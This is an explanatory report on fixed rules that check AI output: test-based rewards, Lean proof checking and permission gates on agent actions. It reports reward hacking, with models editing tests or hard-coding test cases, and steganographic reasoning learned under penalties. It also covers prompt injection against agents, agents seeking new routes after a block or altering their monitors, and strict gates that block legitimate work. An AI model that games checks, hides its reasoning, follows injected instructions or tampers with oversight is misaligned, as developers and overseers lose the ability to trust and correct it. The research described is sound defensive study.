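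These studies used different questions and definitions, so they don't give a single figure for how much suppression happens inside Chinese models. They show that refusals can fall while suppression continues. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes DeepSeek's May 2025 model as the company's most tightly controlled up to that point, giving stock official answers to political questions.

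Official Chinese positions can also appear in answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then praised the Chinese Communist Party's foreign policy. On the ten worst-affected topics, Chinese positions replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used an AI model to score the replies. It also sent the requests through an intermediary that may have added its own instructions.

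## Unit tests and proof checkers as judges of AI work

A keyword list acts on a chatbot's reply after the model has written it. Developers also use fixed rules to decide which outputs to reward in training and whether to accept finished work. Unit tests serve both purposes for computer programs, and proof checkers serve them for mathematics. Under heavy pressure from capable models, unit tests have been much less reliable than proof checkers.

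### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output. Developers can get one from a reward model, a neural network that they train to predict which replies people prefer, but the model in training may learn to write whatever the reward model overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek saw this kind of reward hacking in large-scale training and therefore avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It used rules instead:

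reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The reward has two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for format. For a maths problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can check it. The format reward requires the model to write its reasoning between set markers. Neither part depends on whether the reasoning is sound, so a lucky guess in the right format gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

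Such a rule needs a known answer or some other test of success. DeepSeek's final stage of training also covered helpfulness and safety, for which the company used neural reward models, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates.

### Three tests and two wrong programs

The usual rule for programs is that they must pass their unit tests. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the number of days in February, and supplies tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A leap year is a year divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. Program A returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for every other year. Program B returns 29 for every year divisible by 4.

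| Year | Tested? | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | yes | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2024 | yes | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2025 | yes | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2028 | no | 29 | **28** | 29 |
| 2100 | no | 28 | 28 | **29** |

Program A is wrong for 96 of the years from 2001 to 2400, and program B is wrong for three. Program A looks like cheating and program B like an honest oversight, but the test results can't distinguish them because both pass every test. A fourth test, for 2028, would expose program A, though its author could then add 2028 as another exception.

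### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated cheating from honest work by making the tests contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. They took tasks from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for short self-contained problems and SWE-bench for repairs to real software projects. In one version of each task, they changed the expected result of a single test, as if a function that returns the number of days in February had to return 30. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone. For SWE-bench, they also discarded any altered task that the original, correct repair could still pass.

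OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially, as program A does.

Stricter instructions reduced the cheating, as did an option to stop and ask for human help. These figures are for tasks with contradictory tests:

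| Measure | Benchmark | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

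The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models but made them do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them and avoided that loss, but models could still use the other shortcuts. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

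These rates measure how often models cheat when no honest solution can pass, not how often they cheat on tasks they can solve.

### Measurements from 2026

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 solvable tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. Coding agents could see tests of each feature on its own. The researchers kept back other tests that used several features together, as a customer would, and measured the gap:

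Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on tasks that need under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that need over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the test inputs in a table.

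Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much reward hacking occurred. The lookup table is a larger version of program A, but an honest mistake like program B's would also produce a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if some had tried and failed to make the features work together. In either case, a developer who relies on the visible tests ends up with a broken program.

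Other measured rates of reward hacking range from 0% to 76.1%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5 and the highest rate, 13.9%, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained using only rule-based rewards. This fits the suspicion that such training teaches models to game rules, though R1-Zero also lacked the other training that most models receive. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges reported reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 76.1%. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are neighbouring versions of one model, so the gap between their rates probably has more to do with the benchmarks' tasks and definitions than with the models. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the *BAITBENCH* rate by only about 6 percentage points.

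*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking on five agent benchmarks generally became more common with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out, though the rates also depended on how many opportunities for it each task left. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tried to find the answers to hard programming problems instead of deriving them, even though the test environment contained no answers.

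Punishing a model for mentioning a shortcut isn't a safe remedy. MemFree's near-copies arose without any training pressure, but Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that penalizing listed words in training can teach a model to use substitutes while still solving the task the same way. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) report in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else is much harder to learn than hiding a message there, although some models learned to reason this way on a task that made hiding convenient.

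### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in which every step has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, as the most popular system among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to take enormous labour. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

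A complete theorem and its proof can also fit on two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. The letter `h` stands for a given proof of "*p* and *q*". The second line builds the required proof out of the two halves of `h`. Lean's kernel, a small program that must approve every proof, checks it as follows:

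1. `h` proves "*p* and *q*", so its second half, `h.2`, proves *q*.
2. Its first half, `h.1`, proves *p*.
3. A proof of *q* paired with a proof of *p* proves "*q* and *p*", as the first line requires.

If the author had written the halves in the original order, the last step would fail, because there would be a proof of *p* where the theorem requires a proof of *q*. A long proof consists of many such steps. Other parts of Lean help the author find them and write them in a convenient notation, but the kernel checks every inference again without relying on those parts.

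A more capable prover doesn't weaken the check. A programmer who knows the unit tests can satisfy them and get every other case wrong, but a proof about all years leaves none unchecked. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a mathematician, a model or a random generator. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory it matters only that a proof exists.

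This is consistent with the theorem that no program can recognise every safe program. The kernel only checks the proof that the prover supplies, so it doesn't have to determine whether the statement is true. It rejects any proof with a gap, even if the statement is true.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

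The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certificate follows four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts had vetted |
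| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it |

People had written the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge and Claude had to prove it and could not substitute an easier one.

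*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Two older kernels gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the definitions. Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check without compiling the code.

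Rubinstein ran separate checks and found no errors either (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. Because the verdict comes from the kernels, and many other people compiled the same code, this is a less serious weakness than it would be if the verdict rested on the agent's judgement.

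On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. As Torres points out, the checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

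### Extra axioms and bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but anyone writing a Lean file can add axioms. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with a file that adds "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean accepts the file, but a one-line command lists the axioms behind any theorem, including the added one. A program can compare that list with an allowlist because the check depends only on form. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

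Such lists can change even when the proof doesn't. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a recheck of the site's 26 Lean files. Under a new release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems relied on a standard axiom that the site's pages had left out. An auditor therefore needs to know which release produced the list.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious because they can let through a false theorem. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had omitted a check on certain definitions. The developers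 had a fix ready an hour after somebody reported the kernel's bug. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the "disproof", because of a different bug.

Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels. To Paulson's knowledge, no independent checker had ever caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This supports using a second checker, but a large kernel still has more places for bugs than a small one.

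A bug can also make a proof checker display the wrong result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a bogus proof. The fault was outside the kernel, and the developers have since fixed it.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude, under human supervision, wrote a formal proof that one of them, con-leche, never accepts a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that formal proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche, so the developers added a version in another programming language. A false proof would now need to exploit flaws in several programs at once to be accepted.

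Models often game unit tests, so Lean's developers had reason to worry that models would look for bugs in Lean too. But by December, Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and giving them the strictest checks.

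### Proofs of the wrong statement

Better kernels don't help when a theorem fails to express what its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But this version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement.

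Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, because the kernel correctly accepts a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found several kinds in collections of Lean problems used to test AI. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version omitted the second part. Others had contradictory assumptions. If a theorem begins "for every number that is less than 3 and greater than 5", any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in another collection, and problems that translation into Lean had made too easy. A model's score on such a collection can therefore be too low or too high.

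Xena also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume it did.

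The more new definitions a statement needs, the more work it takes to check. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines using definitions that experts had already vetted. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Programmers can also use proofs in place of unit tests. Langley cites seL4, a project whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving their software correct as designing and writing it, and expects AI to do much of this kind of work. For the February function, a formal statement of the calendar's rule would cover every year, and neither program A nor program B could satisfy it. But if the programmer wrote the rule as "every fourth year", the proof checker would accept a proof that program B is correct,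 and the program would still give February 2100 a 29th day.

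## Permission rules on the actions of AI agents

When an AI agent makes payments, sends emails or runs commands, an output filter must check each action before it takes effect, because asking the model to try again does not reverse a payment. A filter in this position is often called a gate. A proof checker, by contrast, can take minutes or days, since a wrong proof does no harm while it is being checked.

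Actions are easier to check than text in one respect. A payment has a recipient and an amount in fixed fields, and any hidden meaning in them doesn't affect the payment, so a program can compare the amount with a limit without interpreting text. But whether a payment is acceptable often depends on earlier payments. The agent also reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and instructions in them may lead it to act against its user (prompt injection).

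### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has access only to the current run, so it can't compare that run with others the program might have made. It also has no information about what the program will do next, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

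Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only "safety properties", a term narrower than everyday safety. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet, and if it has, the monitor halts the program before the next message. Other rules fail for different reasons:

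| Rule | When a violation shows | Can halting enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | at the message | yes |
| Every customer who pays is eventually served | never, since service may still come | no |
| Nobody waits more than 60 seconds | after 60 seconds | no, because the monitor can't stop the clock |
| Outputs reveal nothing about a secret | only by comparison with runs on other secrets | no |

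A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but this is not sufficient, because the third rule is a safety property that a monitor cannot enforce. For the second rule, a monitor could stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except serving the customer, but the seller could still do nothing.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one its owner wants. Schneider notes that monitors presented as protection against leaks work this way. The stricter rule also blocks some actions that the owner's rule would allow.

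### Delaying and altering actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with more powers. Some can suppress an action and let the program continue, and others can insert an action. An edit automaton can do both, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

One of their examples is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger must show a ticket, before or after boarding. If someone boards without having shown one, a monitor that can only halt cannot enforce the rule, because the passenger may be about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions makes the passenger show the ticket at once. If the passenger then shows it again, that does no harm.

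An edit automaton can also enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It holds the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, it never sends the payment.

This gain depends on the monitor being free to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that the ability to suppress and insert actions adds nothing when the program could do anything and the monitor must pass each action of a legitimate run before the program moves on to the next. They expect that requirement to suit interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Most agents are interactive in this sense. If the monitor holds an agent's payment in a queue, the agent must either wait or plan its next step on the false assumption that the money has been sent.

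For a payment agent, it is usually simpler to reverse the order and forbid any payment without prior confirmation. This rule is a safety property, which an ordinary gate can enforce.

### A cap, a revocation and personal data

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. It has three rules:

- Transfers to any one recipient may not exceed a fixed total per day.
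- After the user revokes access, the assistant may send nothing more.
- The assistant may not email personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients.

For the first rule, the gate keeps a separate counter for each combination of recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer of *v*, the gate adds *v* to the current total *s* and compares the sum with the cap *c*. If *s* + *v* is greater than *c*, it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone. Otherwise it passes the transfer and the sum becomes the new total. With an invented cap of £500:

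| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, £300 to Ana | £0 | £300 | pass |
| Monday, £150 to Ana | £300 | £450 | pass |
| Monday, £100 to Ana | £450 | £550 | block |
| Monday, £50 to Ana | £450 | £500 | pass |
| Monday, £400 to Ben | £0 | £400 | pass |
| Tuesday, £100 to Ana | £0 | £100 | pass |

The gate never has to reset a counter, because each day has its own. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't influence, or the agent could get another £500 allowance by writing tomorrow's date. Amounts also must not be negative, since a transfer of −£200 would let the agent transfer an extra £200.

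The revocation rule needs even less memory, only a yes-or-no flag that records whether the user has revoked access. Once the flag is set, the gate blocks every message.

These two rules can be exact because they depend only on recorded facts, such as the recipient, the amount, the date and whether a revocation has occurred. The third rule is partly exact, since a program can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. But whether an email contains personal data depends on what it means. A colleague may know who "The patient in room 4 is doing better" refers to, while a stranger may not. A person or a program has to judge whether the email contains personal data, and the gate will act on that judgment even when it is wrong.

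An operator who can't accept those mistakes could forbid all email to unapproved recipients. That rule is exact, and enforcing it also enforces the one the operator wanted, but it blocks a harmless reply to a new customer.

### The theorem for fixed gates

Ray proves that a fixed gate can enforce a rule with no misses and no false blocks if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate must have the right kind of memory to tell every permitted history from every forbidden one. (Ray sets aside rules that no behaviour at all could satisfy.)

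It is easy to see why the conditions are sufficient. The gate keeps its record up to date and blocks exactly those actions that would take the history from permitted to forbidden. To see why the rule must be a safety property, suppose that some gate did enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation":

1. The agent proposes a payment. A confirmation may follow, in which case the whole run is legitimate, so the gate has to pass the payment.
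2. In another run, the agent proposes the same payment and never confirms it. Up to the payment the two runs are identical, so the gate passes it here too.
3. Nobody can recall the payment, so the second run breaks the rule.

The same reasoning works for any rule that isn't a safety property, and Ray shows that letting the gate make random choices doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that every action reaches the gate before it takes effect, and that a block has no effect of its own on the outside world. It also assumes that every yes-or-no answer the gate receives from elsewhere, such as "this email contains personal data", is correct. Because it takes such judgements as given, the theorem is compatible with the proofs that no filter can judge meaning in every case.

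The assumption that every action is observed is probably the hardest for an operator to satisfy. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep in the system. An agent with command-line access has many ways to send a message.

### When the gate relies on a judge

Suppose a language model scores each email for the risk that it contains personal data, and the gate blocks any email above a threshold. Ray writes roc(*β*) for the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on this score can achieve while missing at most a share *β* of violations. As *β* falls, roc(*β*) rises or stays the same. By a 1933 statistical result of Neyman and Pearson, no rule based on the score can get below this curve. To do better, the operator has to give the model more information or use a better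 model.

The operator can choose the threshold from examples. To keep the chance of any violation across the agent's *H* actions to at most *δ*, it is enough that each violation has at most a *δ*/*H* chance of passing. Given *n* known violations, Ray sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest of their scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × *δ*/*H*, rounded down. If *k* is zero, the gate must block everything.

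To guarantee a risk of at most 10% over 20 actions, the operator needs 199 examples of violations before the gate can pass anything. Ray tried the method with 23 models as judges on AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to hostile instructions meant to divert them. AgentDojo contains only 35 hostile instructions, and Ray used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With a target risk of 5% for a single action, all 23 gates blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the gate using Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

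The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the examples. Ray made one small change to the judges' input text without changing the underlying request. At a fixed threshold, this change raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such a change can't affect the cap or the revocation rule because neither uses that text.

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that companies already use to screen chatbots:

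| Test | Violations caught | Violations missed | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sample agent actions | 85% | 15% | 9% |
| 132 AgentDojo instructions | 54% | 46% | 10% |

Llama Guard caught 96% of harmful requests to chatbots in tests by Xin and colleagues, but it did poorly on AgentDojo. Ray's explanation is that a classifier trained to recognise harmful content only partly recognises breaches of an agent's rules. For example, a request to forward a file contains nothing offensive, even if the file is going to a thief. The AgentDojo test was also rather unfair to every judge, because it didn't show who had given the instructions.

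### What an agent does after a block

When a filter blocks a chatbot's reply, the conversation may end there, but an agent whose action is blocked still has a task to finish and may look for another way to do it. This is the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem in practice. It undermines the usual test of permission rules, which is to collect actions from an agent working without the rules and count how many they would have blocked.

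Ray uses two imaginary agents to prove that tests without a gate cannot reveal how much blocking an agent needs to reach a given level of safety. When no gate interferes, the two agents behave identically, and a judge gives their actions identical scores. After a block, the first agent does nothing harmful, but the second may propose another violation, so it needs more blocking to be equally safe.

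A gate that stores the score of a blocked proposal can use it when screening the agent's next attempt. In another invented example, the agent gets one retry, which is much more likely to be harmful if the blocked proposal looked risky. To keep the risk at 5%, a gate that applies the same threshold every time has to block an average of 1.14 legitimate proposals per task, while one that stores the first score has to block only 0.55.

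Ray then ran a small agent on AgentDojo's tasks, 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. Both gates used versions of Qwen 2.5 as judges.

| Gate | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four actions in five. The lenient gate's reduction could be chance.

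To see whether blocking had also caused attacks, Ray reran the 389 cases in the three groups of tasks where attacks ever succeeded and compared the results case by case. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking leads the agent to take different steps.

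That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the first run without a gate and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to any gate. Some of the new attacks may have occurred for the same reasons. A third run without a gate would have shown how many to expect.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

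Whether an action is legitimate often depends on who asked for it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with the same action and instruction, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from material the agent had read. A judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, while the smallest gave equal scores in every pair.

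*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that doesn't leave this distinction to a judge. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Ana the report she mentioned in her last email.

1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Ana's last email, extracts the name of the report, fetches the file and sends it to Ana.
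2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the report. It has no access to any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against fixed rules, such as "send a file only to people who already have permission to read it".

If Ana's email contains a hidden instruction to transfer £500 to a stranger, the first model never receives it, the second can't make transfers, and the program has no step that sends money. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change which steps the program takes, even if both models are easy to fool.

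Untrusted data can still change the values that go into those steps, so protection against leaks depends on the rules someone has written for each tool. For example, a malicious email could name the wrong report, and only the rule about who may read that report could then prevent a leak. CaMeL also does not stop an email from misleading the second model into writing a false summary if the user asked for a summary.

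With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Ray's agent completed far fewer tasks even without a gate, but it was a small model, so the two experiments don't show which protection reduces task completion more. Some losses are built into CaMeL's design, because if a user says "do whatever the email asks", the steps can't be fixed before anyone has read the email.

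### Which threats can rules decide?

Two papers from 2026 test rules on agents' commands and requests more broadly. The first, *AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026), compared several filters on 300 sample actions. A "miss" here includes a dangerous action that received only a warning.

| Filter | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0% |
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 5.4% | 2.3% |
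| The same rules plus a language model as judge | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit designed for chatbots | 0% | 96.2% |

The 170 rules did well on 300 actions that Yang had used during development. In a second paper, also titled *AgentTrust*, Yang (June 2026) tested the rules on 189 new actions. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8, working alone as a judge, missed 4.6% and flagged 1.7%.

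Yang divides threats into two types. A "lexical" threat has a recognisable signature, such as a command to erase an entire disk, and rules can catch it. In a "semantic" threat, the harmful action looks like a harmless one. For example, a thief may read a stored password with exactly the same command that an engineer uses to read it when repairing a fault. Yang argues that no rule, however carefully written, can distinguish the two uses.

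To test this, Yang wrote extra rules for cloud services and tried them on the new actions. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%. According to the paper, the semantic categories did not move at all, which would be strong support for the division. But the paper's own table of results labels five categories as semantic, and two of them improved:

| Category labelled semantic | Before the extra rules | After | Opus 4.8 as judge |
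|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Monitoring tasks that look suspicious | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Automated building and deployment | 36% | 48% | 96% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Yang counts the last two among the categories with stable signatures. If a category is reclassified once rules work on it, it can't be evidence that rules never work on its original type. The samples are also small. With 189 actions in eight categories, one action changes the result for an average-sized category by about 4 percentage points.

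If a harmless and a harmful action are the same string of characters, a language model that reads only the string can't tell them apart. So where Opus 4.8 judged correctly from the action alone, the action must have contained a clue. In some of Yang's examples, the clue is the destination of the data, which a rule can also check. The extra rules' failure on databases therefore shows that useful rules are hard to write, and perhaps that one author couldn't think of better ones, but it doesn't show that no useful rules exist.

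Yang's division also has no obvious place for rules that depend on earlier actions. A transfer of £100 to Ana has no dangerous signature, and nobody needs to guess at its purpose. Whether it breaks the cap depends on how much Ana has already received. It is more useful for an operator to ask whether the record contains the facts needed to decide a case. If it does, a rule can in principle decide the case, although writing the rule may take more work than using a judge. If the decision depends on somebody's purpose, neither a rule nor a judge can find that purpose in the command.

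### Permitted harm, blocked work and tired reviewers

An exact rule can still allow a lot of harm. The £500 cap applies to each recipient, so an agent under an attacker's influence could send £500 to each of twenty accounts and lose £10,000 in a day without breaking it. The rule's strength then depends on how hard it is for the attacker to substitute another account. A second counter for the day's total would close this gap, and Ray's theory covers such counters too. But neither rule would stop a thief who takes only £500 a day from one user.

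Approved channels have a similar weakness. Yang describes an allowlist that lets an agent upload files to the company's own storage service. If an attacker can read part of that storage, stolen data can leave by the approved route, because the rule checks only the destination of the files and not their contents.

Strict gates also block legitimate work, sometimes without preventing any attacks. In the largest group of Ray's AgentDojo tasks, none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the agent's actions there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

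Many systems ask a person to try to avoid blocking harmless actions. The June version of AgentTrust never blocked a harmless action outright in any of Yang's tests, but it could attach a warning or hold the action for review. Someone then has to deal with the false alarm.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a person has to approve everything the filter flags. At the rates in Yang's May paper, the 170 rules would flag about 23 safe actions and 9.5 dangerous ones. Adding the judge would raise these numbers to 89 and 9.9. The reviewer would face about 144 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous action that reached them. If the longer queue made the reviewer carelessly approve just one dangerous action in twenty, the judge's whole advantage would be gone. (The calculation is rough, partly because the study counts a dangerous action with only a warning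 as missed.)

Reviewers with approval fatigue approve flagged actions without checking them carefully. The filter's log would still record that a person had approved each one, so the failure would look like human consent. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for CaMeL, whose users may have to approve actions that its rules would otherwise block. Exact rules, such as a cap on transfers, help because they can allow or block an action without a reviewer.

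### Keeping the rule out of the agent's reach

A gate is software, and an agent that can run commands may be able to change it. Ligatti and colleagues write that a monitor can't enforce anything meaningful if a program can corrupt the monitor's code or data. Schneider likewise requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's rules or its memory. For the cap, protecting the memory matters as much as protecting the rules, because an agent that could reset Ana's counter to zero could get past the cap without changing the rule.

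OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions. A rule that an agent can alter can therefore fail even without an attacker.

AgentTrust's first version is exposed to this because it runs in the same process as the software that operates the agent. Yang assumes in the May paper that nobody has tampered with AgentTrust. It handles accidental failures better, since the action waits for a person if the judge is unavailable or the filter crashes.

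The safest place for the cap is probably the bank's payment service. The service could keep the counters on its own machines, take the date from its own clock and refuse any transfer over the limit, whichever program requested it. The agent's credential would let it request payments but not change limits. Even if the agent rewrote every file on its own computer, including any local copy of the rule, Ana would still receive no more than £500 a day.

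## What auditors gain from fixed rules, and what they lose

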